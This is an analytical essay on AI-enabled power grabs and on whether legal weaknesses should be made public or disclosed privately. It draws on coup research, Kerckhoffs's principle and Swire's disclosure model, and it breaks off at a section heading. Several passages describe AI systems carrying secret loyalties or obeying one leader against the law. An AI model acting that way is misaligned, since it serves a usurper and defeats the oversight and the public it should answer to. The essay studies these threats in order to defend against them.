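# Public awareness and legal reform against AI-enabled power grabs

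## The threat, the legal safeguards and the question of who must know

An AI-enabled power grab is an illegitimate seizure of political power by one person or a small group, made possible by their control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers who study the danger want laws, among other measures, to help prevent it. They disagree about how many people must understand the threat before such laws can be passed and remain effective, and about whether telling more people makes a country safer or less safe.

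Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) set out the threat at length in *AI-Enabled Coups*, written for Forethought, an Oxford research organisation that studies the arrival of very capable AI. They use "coup" broadly, to cover both a seizure of power by force and the slower process in which an elected leader removes the checks on his own power one at a time until he answers to nobody. Each step of that process can be lawful when the leader takes it, so the definition has to depend on legitimacy rather than legality.

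Davidson and colleagues count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but military coups are very rare in robust democracies. The gradual removal of checks has affected stronger democracies than coups have. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from later in 2025, Davidson pointed to Hungary and to Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades before it became authoritarian.

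AI could make both kinds of seizure easier because every ruler so far has needed other people. Soldiers, civil servants and workers have to cooperate, and any of them can refuse, leak or stall. Davidson and colleagues name three risk factors that would weaken this check:

- Political or military leaders could replace human staff with AI systems that are loyal to them alone.
- Someone inside an AI project could build in a secret loyalty, so that a system seems to serve the law and the public while it serves one person.
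- A few executives or officials could keep for themselves AI that outperforms the best human experts at strategy, weapons design or hacking.

They think the people most likely to attempt a power grab are leaders of frontier AI projects (those that build the most capable systems), heads of state and military officials. They make no claim about how many such people want absolute power, and they think the most plausible scenarios begin with someone who wants much less. All three risk factors depend on AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025, and the two kinds of loyalty matter only if governments and armies adopt the systems. Davidson told AXRP that he puts the probability for the United States at about 10 per cent, but he warned that the number was "very made up", so it is evidence that he takes the risk seriously and little more.

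### Safeguards that depend on law

Much of the defence that Davidson and colleagues propose is technical or internal to AI companies, such as training systems to refuse to help with power grabs, auditing them for secret loyalties, and securing them against the company's own executives. But three of their proposals concern how a state arranges and limits power, and law is the natural way to carry those out.

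Distributed control of military AI means that no individual can command enough of it to overthrow the government. Orders would pass through several officers in the ordinary hierarchy or need approval from several senior officials, possibly with a court able to veto them. The armed forces would also rely on more than one AI developer, so that one compromised supplier could not affect all of their AI systems.

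A ban on partisan use would confine government AI to legitimate functions of the state and forbid officials from using it to entrench themselves. Such a ban would be hard to draft because drafters would have to distinguish entrenchment from a government's proper use of the civil service to carry out the programme it was elected on.

Oversight of AI projects means people outside a company or agency learn what its systems can do, who uses them, for what purpose, and with how much computing power. Davidson and colleagues want governments to build the technical expertise for this in the legislature as well as the executive. They also want protection for whistleblowers, in case the official channels fail.

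Each proposal addresses an institutional weakness, meaning a gap or ambiguity in law or procedure that someone could use to escape a check on their power. In an interview with AXRP, Davidson gave the example that under current US law it might be completely legal to program military robots to follow only the commander-in-chief's instructions. A repair would be a change in the law or a court ruling that closes the gap. But later in the interview, he said that the legal position of automated military systems, and who has authority over buying them, still needed research. Someone has to establish that a weakness exists before anyone can repair it or keep it secret.

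The law on AI companies is uncertain in a similar way. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 US and EU laws and proposals to see whether these texts cover AI that a company uses only internally, where the researchers fear that power could accumulate undetected. They found that "deploy" could be read broadly enough to cover internal use in most cases, and that some definitions covered it expressly. Where the wording is not explicit, a company can argue for the narrower meaning until a legislature clarifies it or a court rules.

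Davidson and colleagues describe a range of rules against power grabs, from laws, which are hard to establish but also hard to remove, to a company's internal policies, which are easier to establish and to remove. The two approaches they consider especially tractable are model specifications, which describe how an AI system should behave, and the terms of contracts between AI companies and governments. Neither needs a vote in a legislature. But a company can rewrite its own specification, and a company and a government can agree to change their contract. The argument for legislation is that company and government leaders are among the people most likely to attempt a power grab, and a law would be harder for them to remove.

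Davidson and colleagues assert more than demonstrate that law is durable, and they concede that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards while seizing power. They think a safeguard is harder to remove if it barely reduces productivity, if its supporters have argued for it convincingly, and if other powerful actors are ready to defend it. Two of these conditions depend on people understanding what the safeguard is for.

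Legal gaps could also do more harm than they used to. One candidate rule is that AI systems should follow the law. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey research on that idea and base its appeal mainly on legitimacy, because legal rules in a democracy ideally come from transparent and publicly accountable processes. However, an AI system that follows only the law will carry out an outrageous order that the law fails to prohibit, while a human officer might refuse. Davidson and colleagues anticipate part of this problem, writing that some acts that would enable a power grab, such as inserting a secret loyalty, may not be illegal and need their own prohibition.

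### What legislators, courts and voters contribute

Legislators write the rules, fund oversight and can demand information, but they won't think to ask about secret loyalties if they have never heard of them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Davidson noted that members of Congress can subpoena information relevant to making laws. He suggested they ask whether anything had already gone wrong in training, and whether a company had tried to sneak a secret loyalty past its own inspections to test them.

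Courts decide what an ambiguous statute means and hold officials to it once somebody brings a case, but they depend on other people to comply. Davidson and colleagues give the example of a supreme court that baselessly claims legislative and executive powers for itself, which the military would be unlikely to go along with. Even a correct ruling against a head of state has force only if officials and officers recognise it as law and act on it.

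Voters can give busy legislators a reason to spend time on a danger that has not yet materialised, and can punish those who later let safeguards lapse. Davidson and colleagues say little about voters. They would ideally make information about AI projects public. Where that is unsafe, they want it shared with the project's employees, officials in the executive, legislators from all major parties and expert bodies, and where possible with academics, allied countries, civil society and journalists. When Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested that the way to prevent a power grab by a head of state was presumably to elect people who would not attempt one, Davidson talked instead about building consensus across society, "especially the checks and balances parts".

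Davidson and colleagues also assign the task of building consensus about the risk to independent actors, meaning people outside both government and the AI companies. They draw on the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will occupy. Nobody knows today who will be able to seize power, so even the powerful gain from rules that would stop anyone from doing so. If enough of them agree on this now, they can keep one another in check later. The argument doesn't settle whether a few hundred well-informed insiders could do this alone or would need the support of an electorate.

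### Private knowledge, publication, awareness and common knowledge

"Telling people" can mean several things. Suppose a tenant discovers that the back door of her apartment block does not lock. If she tells only the landlord, who can fix it, she has given a private briefing. If she pins a note to a basement board that nobody reads, she has published the information. Public awareness exists once most of the tenants know that the door does not lock, even if each of them assumes the neighbours have no idea. If she announces it at a meeting with every tenant present, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows, everyone knows that the others know, and so on. Common knowledge lets the tenants do things together that none of them would risk alone, such as withholding the rent.

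The same distinctions apply to a power grab. Davidson and colleagues made their report public, but publication does not show how many legislators or voters have absorbed the argument. A private briefing can give one committee chair a far better understanding than a year of press coverage gives the public.

Leaving a gap in the legal safeguards unfixed and hoping that nobody tries to exploit it means relying on security through obscurity. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) traces computer security's long tradition of opposing this approach back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in the 19th century. The classic statement of that opposition is Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Whether the same is true of a constitution is disputed. Someone who knows of a gap can also warn the public that the safeguards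 need checking without revealing where the gap is.

### A strong and a weak thesis

The case for raising public awareness has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that legislators will not pass laws against AI-enabled power grabs, and courts and officials will not enforce them, unless they and the voters understand the threat. The weak version is that awareness makes reform more likely or brings it sooner. Speed matters because Davidson and colleagues want safeguards in place by the time AI can meaningfully assist a power grab, and they worry that AI could gain this ability before good rules exist.

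The strong form is a universal claim, so a single effective law that legislators passed quietly, or for some unrelated reason, would refute it. If the broad readings that Stix and colleagues describe hold up in court, some existing laws may already restrain internal uses of AI that few voters have ever thought about. Davidson told AXRP that "coup" sounds extreme and accusatory in many contexts, and that he often prefers to speak of system integrity, checks and balances and the rule of law. He told 80,000 Hours that there are plenty of reasons to want the safeguards without even raising the risk of one person seizing absolute power. A legislature that adopted them for those reasons would have reformed the law without public awareness of the threat. A few experts and drafters would still have to understand the threat well enough to check that the law blocks it, whatever its official purpose,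 so the strong form holds for them but not for the electorate.

Davidson's remarks give more support to the weak form. He told 80,000 Hours that power is still widely distributed, and that if people understand well what AI can do, what the risks are and how inadequate present safeguards are, that can lead them to demand more. He acknowledged that people may see the danger coming and still lose the political battle to opposing interests. He also doubted that raising awareness is "unambiguously good", because the issue could become polarised, and he advised anyone speaking prominently in public not to point at individuals. These are a researcher's judgements about politics. Testing the weak form requires evidence of how legislatures and courts behave, ideally from cases in which comparable weaknesses received different amounts of publicity.

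Opponents of publicity reject even the weak form because they think publicly explaining an institutional weakness also informs and provokes the people the law is meant to stop. They also argue that the few officials who can repair the law can learn what they need in a private briefing.

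## The case for openness

Locksmiths had the same dispute long before anyone applied it to law. In 1851, the American locksmith A. C. Hobbs picked locks made by Bramah and Chubb, two respected English firms. Some people objected that discussing the method openly would show thieves what to do. Hobbs and George Dodd answered them in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), which Dodd compiled partly from material Hobbs supplied and Hobbs proofread.

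They answered that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and had known a good deal about picking locks before locksmiths discussed it. Dishonest people will probably be the first to exploit a weak lock, so the owner loses most by not knowing about the weakness. They compared the affair to a recent scare about adulterated milk in London. Milkmen already knew the tricks, and exposing the tricks only taught customers to look more carefully at what they bought. They also expected criticism to push inventors to make better locks.

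The rogues probably did not know this much. In *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys*, Price complained that Hobbs had taught the method to every lock-picker in England who had the tools and dexterity to use it. He added that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had explained it nearly twenty years earlier, but that very few people knew, which he thought fortunate for the security of the nation's safes. If Price was right, most of the people who could have exploited the weakness had not learned of it from print, and Hobbs did tell thieves something new.

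But the publicity also led Bramah to improve the lock that Hobbs had picked. It had stood in the firm's window for years with a public challenge attached, and by Price's account it lacked at least three of the firm's more recent improvements. After Hobbs opened it, Bramah fitted the improvements and put the lock back with its challenge. The firm already knew how to make a better lock, and the public defeat gave it a reason to upgrade the one on display. The defeat was mild, since the lock was forty years old and Hobbs needed sixteen days to open it, according to a note in a later edition of the treatise.

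### Kerckhoffs and Shannon

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs made a more exact argument about military ciphers. He listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the army should not have to keep the cipher's tables, code books and machines secret, only its key, a short piece of information that the correspondents can memorise and change.

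His reason was that a few people who exchange letters for a short time can keep an ingenious arrangement secret, but an army's commanders have to use the same system indefinitely and cannot change it whenever they like. Once many people hold a code book, the enemy might capture one in any engagement, even if nobody in the army is corrupt. He therefore wanted the French army to accept only a system that its military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries could copy.

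Kerckhoffs also thought that secrecy misled the people who relied on it. During the Russo-Turkish War, a coded dispatch reached the French war ministry while the head of the cipher office was away. The minister did not have the key, so he asked a staff officer to try to read the message without it. Within hours, the officer had broken a cipher that the ministry trusted. Kerckhoffs blamed this kind of overconfidence partly on the lack of serious published work on codebreaking, and he argued that officers would keep making blunders until they studied the subject.

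The American mathematician Claude Shannon built the principle into a mathematical theory. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), he assumed throughout that "the enemy knows the system being used". He called this assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, but also realistic in the long run, because a designer has to expect the enemy to discover the system eventually. If the enemy does not yet know which of three ciphers an army uses, Shannon's theory treats the choice of cipher as part of the key. Hiding the cipher adds only a little security, because it multiplies the number of possibilities by about three, whereas a cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another already has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys.

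Computer security experts have mostly kept this view. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* grants that a well-built system may be even harder to attack if its owner also hides how it works. It objects to relying on secrecy with little other protection, because this gives the owner a false sense of safety. CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, holds that obscurity works in many cases but agrees that nobody should depend on it as the primary protection.

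### From ciphers to law

Whether this applies to law depends partly on who the attackers are. Heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects can pay good lawyers to read statutes closely, and they may eventually have AI that does it better. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that once AI outperforms the best humans at political strategy and similar skills, a company leader who secretly diverted 1 per cent of the firm's computing power could have the equivalent of a million capable people working on how to seize power. The number is speculative, but even a small fraction of that effort would probably uncover a gap in a public statute, so keeping quiet about the gap would mainly hide it from people who might have closed it.

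Unlike Kerckhoffs's enemy, who had to capture a code book, these attackers would also not have to steal anything, because legislatures publish their statutes and courts publish their rulings. A lawyer who writes an article about a gap in a statute is describing a text that anyone can obtain. The article can still do harm, as Price's story about the encyclopaedia suggests, because it saves an attacker the work of noticing that two obscure provisions leave a gap between them. The argument is also weaker for company policies and for contracts between AI developers and governments, which may not be public.

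Lecture notes from Boston University argue that publicly known designs for security technology receive more scrutiny, so their problems are more likely to be found early. Law on military AI could benefit from the same openness because the relevant knowledge is scattered. A constitutional lawyer may not know how a developer could limit whose orders a robot follows, and an engineer may not know which statute governs the chain of command. A closed meeting of a few officials could easily lack one kind of expertise or the other.

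But publishing a weakness leads to scrutiny only if somebody has the time, the expertise and a reason to examine it. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that opening up software improves its security only if people study the code and the developers fix bugs promptly. It also cites the worry that people who benefit from open software have too little incentive to work on it. Statutes have the same problem, because hardly anybody reads them even though they are public.

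If a company publishes its AI's model specification, outsiders can point out ambiguities and press for answers. For example, a specification might tell the AI to follow lawful government instructions without explaining what to do when a president and a court disagree about what is lawful. Staff may overlook this problem, or their managers may prefer to leave it open. Outsiders can also compare the system's later behaviour with the published text, and they will notice if the company quietly rewrites it. Davidson made a related claim about internal risk assessments. He told 80,000 Hours that a power grab is much less likely if a company publishes its best analyses of how dangerous its systems are, including the threat from insiders, and if many people take part in those analyses.

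The last part of the argument is that laws, unlike software, are normally repaired in public. A software company can fix a flaw in private and send out an update, but repairing a law takes a legislature or a court. Legislators vote on a text that anybody can read, and a bill's sponsors usually have to explain why it deserves a place on a crowded agenda. They might give some other reason for it, as Davidson suggested they could, but a careful reader can often infer the gap from the proposed amendment. An institutional weakness is therefore hard to keep secret until it is repaired, so the practical question is often how long to wait before going public.

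Citizens also have some claim to know about a serious gap in their constitution, regardless of which side benefits from openness or whether it speeds up the repair. People cannot opt out of banking or automated decisions about them, and *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* suggests that such technologies need ways to earn public trust even though most people will never understand how they work. Citizens have even less choice about their constitution. The claim to know can conflict with their safety, however, and most people would give safety considerable weight.

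### Where the analogy breaks down

Kerckhoffs could let the design of a cipher system become public because the key stayed secret, but a constitution has no key. It resembles a cipher with only one possible key, which Shannon treated as a degenerate case with no secrecy because the enemy knows everything the intended reader knows. Anyone who argues for publishing a legal design because its security lies elsewhere therefore has to explain where it lies.

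The missing key does not help the case for keeping quiet about legal gaps, though. *Security by Obscurity*, a short essay from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, explains why keys make better secrets than designs do. People can use different keys at different times and places, which limits the damage when one leaks, and they can calculate how much work it would take to guess a random key. A country cannot replace an unnoticed legal gap with a fresh one after the secret gets out, and nobody can estimate how long a determined lawyer would need to find it. The essay advises great care in choosing which secrets to rely on, and by this standard a legal gap is a bad choice.

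Lawmakers could limit secrecy to details that, like a cryptographic key, can be changed after a leak. A statute might provide for unannounced inspections of AI projects and make every rule about them public except the dates and the exact tests, which the inspectors could change if they leaked. Other safeguards need hardly any secrecy. If an order to military AI requires approval from several senior officials, a would-be usurper gains little from reading the rule. Kerckhoffs's principle, that a designer should assume the adversary knows how the system works, is good advice for someone drafting such a law, since the person it is meant to stop will probably have read it.

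The defence of a constitution also depends on what people understand in a way that a cipher does not, and this favours openness. A cipher can keep a message secret even if the clerk using it has no idea why it is strong, but an unlawful order fails only if the officers who receive it recognise it as unlawful and expect others to refuse as well. Telling officers about a weakness in the law can make it harder to exploit even before anyone changes the law, because they will be watching for it.

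Laws are slow to repair, which is a reason against publishing their flaws. Bramah needed only to refit one lock, but a legislature may take years to amend a statute, and amending a constitution is usually harder still. A would-be usurper can therefore learn about a weakness long before it is fixed. CERIAS warns that even in computing, people who publish flaws to force a fix often harm the public they claim to defend. It prefers to build systems with several layers of protection, so that a known flaw is tolerable until somebody deals with it. Where a legal system has such layers, publishing a flaw in one of them is much less dangerous.

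Kerckhoffs's principle also concerns how to design a system, not when to announce a flaw in one already in use. It requires designers to assume that the enemy knows the method, but it does not require anyone to publish it. A person could consistently believe that lawmakers should draft every statute as though a would-be dictator had read it, and that a lawyer who finds a gap today should tell only the committee that can close it.

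Besides stating his principle, Kerckhoffs exposed weaknesses in ciphers that French military teachers were still recommending. Gantmann and Akhawe point out in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that his article was what security researchers now call an attack paper, a publication that shows how to break existing systems. Kerckhoffs anticipated objections and wrote that he did not believe he was behaving as a bad citizen. He compared himself to Dlandol, who in 1793 had published the keys to ciphers that French royalists were using against the Republic. The comparison is weak because Dlandol exposed the enemy's ciphers, while Kerckhoffs exposed his own army's. A better defence is that the war ministry was reportedly considering a replacement for its code book, so his criticism came when it could still affect the choice.

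Security researchers have since worked out a compromise called coordinated disclosure. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* describes it as telling the developer about a flaw privately, then publishing after a delay that leaves time for a fix. Researchers also generally expect a published attack to come with ideas for preventing it. Both practices could carry over to law, but the delay would have to be far longer, and a legislature has no team that can fix a reported flaw on its own. Publishing a legal weakness together with a draft amendment seems easier to arrange and would give legislators something to vote on.

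### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

The legal scholar Peter Swire tried to work out why computer security experts and soldiers disagree so sharply about secrecy. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), he used the example of a military base, which nobody would expect to reveal where its booby traps are. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), he generalised from such cases by asking how much a disclosure helps attackers, by tipping them off to a vulnerability they would have missed, and how much it helps defenders, by teaching them to fix the vulnerability or alerting more of them to it. Combining the answers gives four situations.

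| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

Disclosure is clearly good in the open-source case and bad in the military case. When it helps both attackers and defenders a lot, the obvious course is to look for a way to tell only the defenders, as advocates of private briefings propose. An institutional weakness could fall into any of the four cases. Pointing out an ambiguity that constitutional lawyers already discuss helps attackers very little, while describing in detail a gap that nobody else has noticed may help them a great deal.

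Swire paid particular attention to whether attackers can learn by trying. A trick or hidden defence works best against the first attack. It works much less well when attackers can probe repeatedly and easily, as hackers can with firewalls, mass-market software and encryption algorithms. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) describes a variable in Swire's model, L, for how much an attacker learns from each attack. Swire rated such factors only as high or low. Secrecy can be useful if L is low or there will be only one attack.

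The best theoretical objection to applying Kerckhoffs's principle to power grabs is that a military coup is close to a one-time attack. Plotters who fail are unlikely to get a second chance, so they cannot test a legal gap and then return with a better plan. If AI lets a small group move from preparation to success very quickly, defenders may also get no warning and no chance to learn from a failed attempt.

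When checks on power are removed gradually, by contrast, L is high and secrecy would protect little. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that Venezuela lost almost all of its checks and balances in the ten to twenty years after Hugo Chávez came to power with a mandate for reform. A leader with that much time can take a step, see whether the courts or his own party object, and adjust, and he can study what worked in other countries. AI could make the two kinds of seizure more alike, because someone planning a single attempt could use it to examine many readings of the law beforehand without risk.

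The value of secrecy also depends on what is hidden. The booby trap on Swire's base is a hidden defence, which harms an intruder who does not know about it. Hiding a gap in the law helps only if the attacker would otherwise have missed it, and a first-time attacker who reads the statute carefully may find it anyway.

Aitel (2004), a security professional writing on a mailing list where Swire had shared the paper, rejected the whole comparison between physical and computer security. One of his objections was that people notice a stolen chair but may not know they have been hacked. Some power grabs are also obvious, while others are hard to detect. Everybody notices tanks in the capital, but people may disagree for years about whether a series of lawful measures amounts to ending democracy, and a secret loyalty in an AI system is meant to go unnoticed. When detection is difficult, it helps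 to have more people who know what to look for.

Swire concluded that secrecy suits a military setting because commanders can identify who is on their side and order those people to adopt a better defence. Disclosure is more useful when many third parties depend on the system, when nobody can inform the defenders without informing others too, and when no hierarchy can make everyone adopt the fix. A democracy fits these conditions quite well. Its defenders include thousands of judges, officers and civil servants, and nobody can order a legislature to pass an amendment. The number and independence of the defenders are therefore reasons for openness about law, while the possibility of a single decisive attack is a reason for secrecy.

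The model does not show who will want to disclose. A follow-up paper, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separates the incentive to compete from the effect on security. A company may keep something secret because secrecy is good for business, whether or not it makes anyone safer. Governments have comparable incentives. A ruling party might keep quiet about a legal gap that enlarges its own powers, even if disclosure would make the country safer.

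### A race between exploitation and repair

Much of the disagreement is about whether publicity speeds up repair more than it speeds up exploitation. The simple model below makes this question precise. Its numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose that a single weakness exists, that someone successfully exploits it at a yearly rate *h*, and that lawmakers repair it at a yearly rate *r*. Both rates are constant, and whichever event comes first ends the race. The chance that exploitation eventually comes first is then

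*h* / (*h* + *r*).

Suppose that when only a few officials know of the weakness, the rate of exploitation, *h*, is 2 per cent and the rate of repair, *r*, is 5 per cent. Repair is then two and a half times as likely as exploitation in any short period. On average, the weakness would be exploited before it is repaired in two of every seven cases, a long-run risk of 28.6 per cent.

Publicity may also inform or provoke attackers, raising the rate of exploitation, *h*, by a proportion *u*. The long-run risk depends only on the ratio of the repair rate, *r*, to *h*, so publicity lowers the risk only if it raises *r* by a larger proportion than *u*. If publicity raises *h* from 2 to 3 per cent, *u* is 0.5, and *r* has to rise by more than half, from 5 to above 7.5 per cent. If publicity raises *r* to 20 per cent, the long-run risk falls to 13.0 per cent.

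So the weak thesis could be true without justifying publicity. If publicity raised the repair rate from 5 to 6 per cent and the exploitation rate from 2 to 3 per cent, reform would come sooner but the country would be less safe.

The answer also depends on how far ahead one looks. The chance that someone exploits the weakness within *T* years is

*h* / (*h* + *r*) × (1 − e^(−(*h* + *r*)*T*)),

where the second factor is the chance that the race has ended by then. With the same numbers, the risk develops as follows.

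| Time since the choice | Private: *h* = 2%, *r* = 5% | Public: *h* = 3%, *r* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| 6 years | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 10 years | 14.4% | 11.7% |
| Long run | 28.6% | 13.0% |

Publicity is worse for about the first six years and better after that. This pattern is general to the model because at first almost no repairs have happened in either case, so the risk is roughly *h* multiplied by the time elapsed, and anything that raises *h* raises the risk. Faster repair takes time to offset that increase. Two people could therefore agree on every number but disagree about whether to publish, because one expects the main danger within two years and the other is thinking about the next thirty.

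The model's constant repair rate makes publicity look better than it should, because it allows a legislature to close the gap on the first day. In practice, a legislature needs time to draft and pass a bill. If no repair can happen in the first two years under either policy, and the rates are as above from then on, the lines cross after nearly eleven years instead of six. It is therefore important to measure how quickly legislatures repair published weaknesses.

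The model also understates the case for publicity because it assumes that the danger begins at once. If a weakness matters only once AI systems can meaningfully assist a power grab, *h* is close to zero until then, and multiplying it by 1.5 does little harm. Suppose such systems are three years away and lawmakers can start work immediately. They have a 45 per cent chance of repairing the weakness before anyone can exploit it if it is public, and a 14 per cent chance if it is kept private. Over the following two years, the risk is 2.6 per cent with publicity and 3.2 per cent without, and it remains lower with publicity after that. This is the strongest reason for publishing early, but it gets weaker as AI improves, and it does not apply to weaknesses that a would-be usurper could already exploit without advanced AI.

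Publicity also does not have to increase *h*. Swire listed deterrence as a possible result of disclosure. If officers and officials who know about a weakness watch for anyone trying to use it, an attempt becomes riskier for the attacker and less likely to succeed. If this effect outweighed the help to attackers, *u* would be negative, and publicity would lower the risk at every horizon as long as it did not also slow repair.

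The strong thesis amounts to saying that *r* is zero without publicity. On that assumption, a private briefing only postpones the problem, because somebody will eventually exploit the weakness if *h* stays at 2 per cent. Even then, at the rates above, publicity is worse for slightly more than four years, since it raises the danger before the repair arrives. But if the private repair rate is above zero, exploitation is no longer certain in the long run under a policy of staying quiet, and a high enough rate makes that policy the safer one. The case against openness therefore needs evidence that officials who learn of a weakness in private will repair it.

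## The case for briefing defenders in private

The case for private briefings assumes that a few officials can repair a legal gap, that they will act once they understand the danger, and that telling everyone else would add more risk than help. It does not assume that the gap can stay hidden forever. In Swire's terms, a disclosure that would help both attackers and defenders should go only to the defenders.

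### How publicity could backfire

The main worry about publicizing the risk of AI-enabled power grabs is that doing so also draws the attention of people who want power. Rose Hadshar, who wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* with Davidson and Finnveden, makes this argument in *Extreme power concentration* (2025), an 80,000 Hours guide for people choosing what to work on.

Publicizing weaknesses in the law could give people the idea of exploiting them. Hobbs and Dodd answered a similar objection by saying that rogues already know their trade, but their answer assumes a rogue who is already looking for a way in. In the scenarios that Davidson and colleagues find most plausible, the person at first wants much less than absolute power. He could employ excellent lawyers for years and never ask them about these weaknesses until a widely discussed article gave him the idea.

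Publicity could also rouse opposition to the safeguards. Someone who stands to gain from concentrated power might ignore a dull amendment about military procurement, but fight it hard once newspapers call it a defence against dictatorship. Such opposition would lower the repair rate, *r*, in the earlier model of a race between exploitation and repair. If publicity raised the exploitation rate, *h*, from 2 to 3 per cent and lowered *r* from 5 to 4 per cent, the long-run risk would rise from 28.6 to 42.9 per cent.

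Hadshar also worries about a scramble for power, in which people try to seize power first because they believe everyone else is trying to consolidate it. Suppose a leader thinks that seizing power would be bad but that a rival seizing it would be much worse, and call these harms *c* and *L*. If moving first would reliably stop the rival, the leader does better by moving whenever he thinks the chance of the rival's attempt is greater than *c*/*L*. If *L* is ten times *c*, any suspicion above 10 per cent is enough. Publicity could raise his suspicion above that level even if the rival has no such plan, and the rival may be making the same calculation about him.

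But the calculation depends on the leader believing that moving first would work. If both leaders know that officers would refuse to help and that the safeguards would hold, neither gains by moving first, and each has less reason to expect the other to try. The danger of a scramble is therefore a reason not to publicise the threat without the safeguards, and it may be a reason to publicise the safeguards.

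Hadshar presents all of this as possible, and she gives no case in which a warning about a power grab helped cause one. Such a case would be hard to find, because anyone who got the idea from an article would have no reason to admit it. She still calls the subject "a bit of a minefield" and advises most people, for now, to bear the risk in mind rather than work on it directly. She says that anyone without good judgement about these dangers, or access to people who have it, should probably work on something else.

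She also advises those who do work on it to use less adversarial language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs". She prefers work that power-seekers would find hard to misuse. A company executive who wants to take over a country gains little from a well-designed audit of his AI systems, but he might gain a lot from a detailed analysis of how someone in his position could succeed.

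However, Hadshar also thinks the world is more likely to avoid the danger if reasonable people know about it and want to prevent it, and she wants laws that require transparency about what AI systems can do and how people use them. Her own guide describes the threat to newcomers, with a scenario about an invented company. She worries mostly about the detail and tone of what people publish.

She also points out that almost everyone would lose from an extreme concentration of power, including most people who are powerful today. This is the best reason to expect officials to act on a private briefing. Senators, for example, would not want the Senate to become powerless, even if voters put no pressure on them. If enough officials see their own interests this way, the repair rate could be well above zero without any publicity, although some of those briefed might be the ones who hope to gain.

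Private briefings should raise the exploitation rate less than publicity does, so they could be worthwhile even if they led to repairs more slowly. Suppose that briefing the right officials doubles the repair rate from 5 to 10 per cent and leaves the exploitation rate at 2 per cent. The chance of exploitation within ten years is then 11.6 per cent, compared with 11.7 per cent in the earlier example of publicity. Over longer periods, publicity is safer. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but they show that a fairly modest response from officials could justify a private approach for a decade.

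### Bargaining out of the spotlight

Laws may also be easier to pass when the public isn't paying attention to them. In 2021, Bazelon and Yglesias argued in the newsletter Slow Boring that this is why the US Congress passes many important bipartisan laws, a side of its work they called "Secret Congress". Their examples include a major rewrite of federal schools policy, $305 billion of infrastructure spending over five years, and the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which set tougher standards for shell companies. Meanwhile, Congress had failed to pass much better-known bills on gun control and the minimum wage.

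Bazelon and Yglesias attribute this to the incentives of the party that does not hold the presidency. When a popular, well-known bill passes with support from both parties, the president looks successful. Votes for Congress closely follow approval of the president, so members of the other party who support the bill make their own defeat more likely. They may also anger primary voters who want them to fight the president. A law that nobody has heard of avoids both risks. The essay quotes the political scientist Frances Lee, who argues that when a president leads on an issue, the parties in Congress move further apart on it because both have a stake in whether the president succeeds.

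Laws against AI-enabled power grabs seem especially vulnerable to this problem. Some would limit the orders a president can give, so the president's party could easily take them as an accusation, and the opposition would be tempted to present them as one. A bill about authorisation procedures for military software might attract votes from both sides that it would lose if its sponsors said it was meant to stop a dictator. Bazelon and Yglesias point out that Congress had recently put a large sum into zero-carbon energy research in a law that nobody thought of as a climate bill. They advise advocates to educate legislative staff and help interested members legislate, instead of launching hashtag campaigns.

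Brown Political Review's *The allure of hidden bipartisanship* suggests that the causation may run the other way. Some bills might get little attention because they are uncontroversial, in which case they would pass with or without publicity. The article notes that a proposed ban on stock trading by members of Congress won support from both parties despite heavy coverage. The example is relevant because the ban would restrain powerful people, although support for a bill is far from enactment. The article also cites the 2021 infrastructure law, which passed the Senate with votes from both parties despite a great deal of attention.

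However, Daniel Stid, who writes about Congress, lists the same infrastructure law among the achievements of the "secret" Congress. Both descriptions are reasonable, because secrecy in a legislature can mean that the public is unaware of a bill, or that it knows about the bill but the negotiators bargain behind closed doors. The infrastructure law is evidence that private bargaining can succeed on a widely watched subject.

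Stid also credits this quiet style of work with the reform of the Electoral Count Act of 1887, which governs how Congress counts the electoral votes for president. Bazelon and Yglesias had been pessimistic about electoral reform in 2021 because no issue was more salient. They advised President Biden to stay as far away as possible and let Senator Joe Manchin negotiate something modest, but predicted that this would probably fail too. Congress passed a bipartisan reform the following year. This is the best example in this literature of quiet bargaining limiting the powerful. But the law's weakness was already public, because the attempt to overturn the 2020 election had exposed its ambiguity.

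None of the laws in these examples was secret either. The Secret Congress argument therefore supports avoiding public awareness, but not security through obscurity. A legislator could publish the full text of a safeguard and still hope that newspapers don't cover it.

Legislators who aren't paying attention may not notice what they are passing, though. Zelizer, a political scientist, opens his dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), with a resolution that the Texas House of Representatives passed unanimously in 1971. It praised Albert DeSalvo, the Boston Strangler, for his "unconventional techniques involving population control and applied psychology". The sponsor had introduced it as a prank. Somebody who wanted to weaken a check on power could exploit the same inattention, so even when an issue draws little notice, a legislature needs at least a few members and staff who read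 bills carefully.

### The argument over a mass movement

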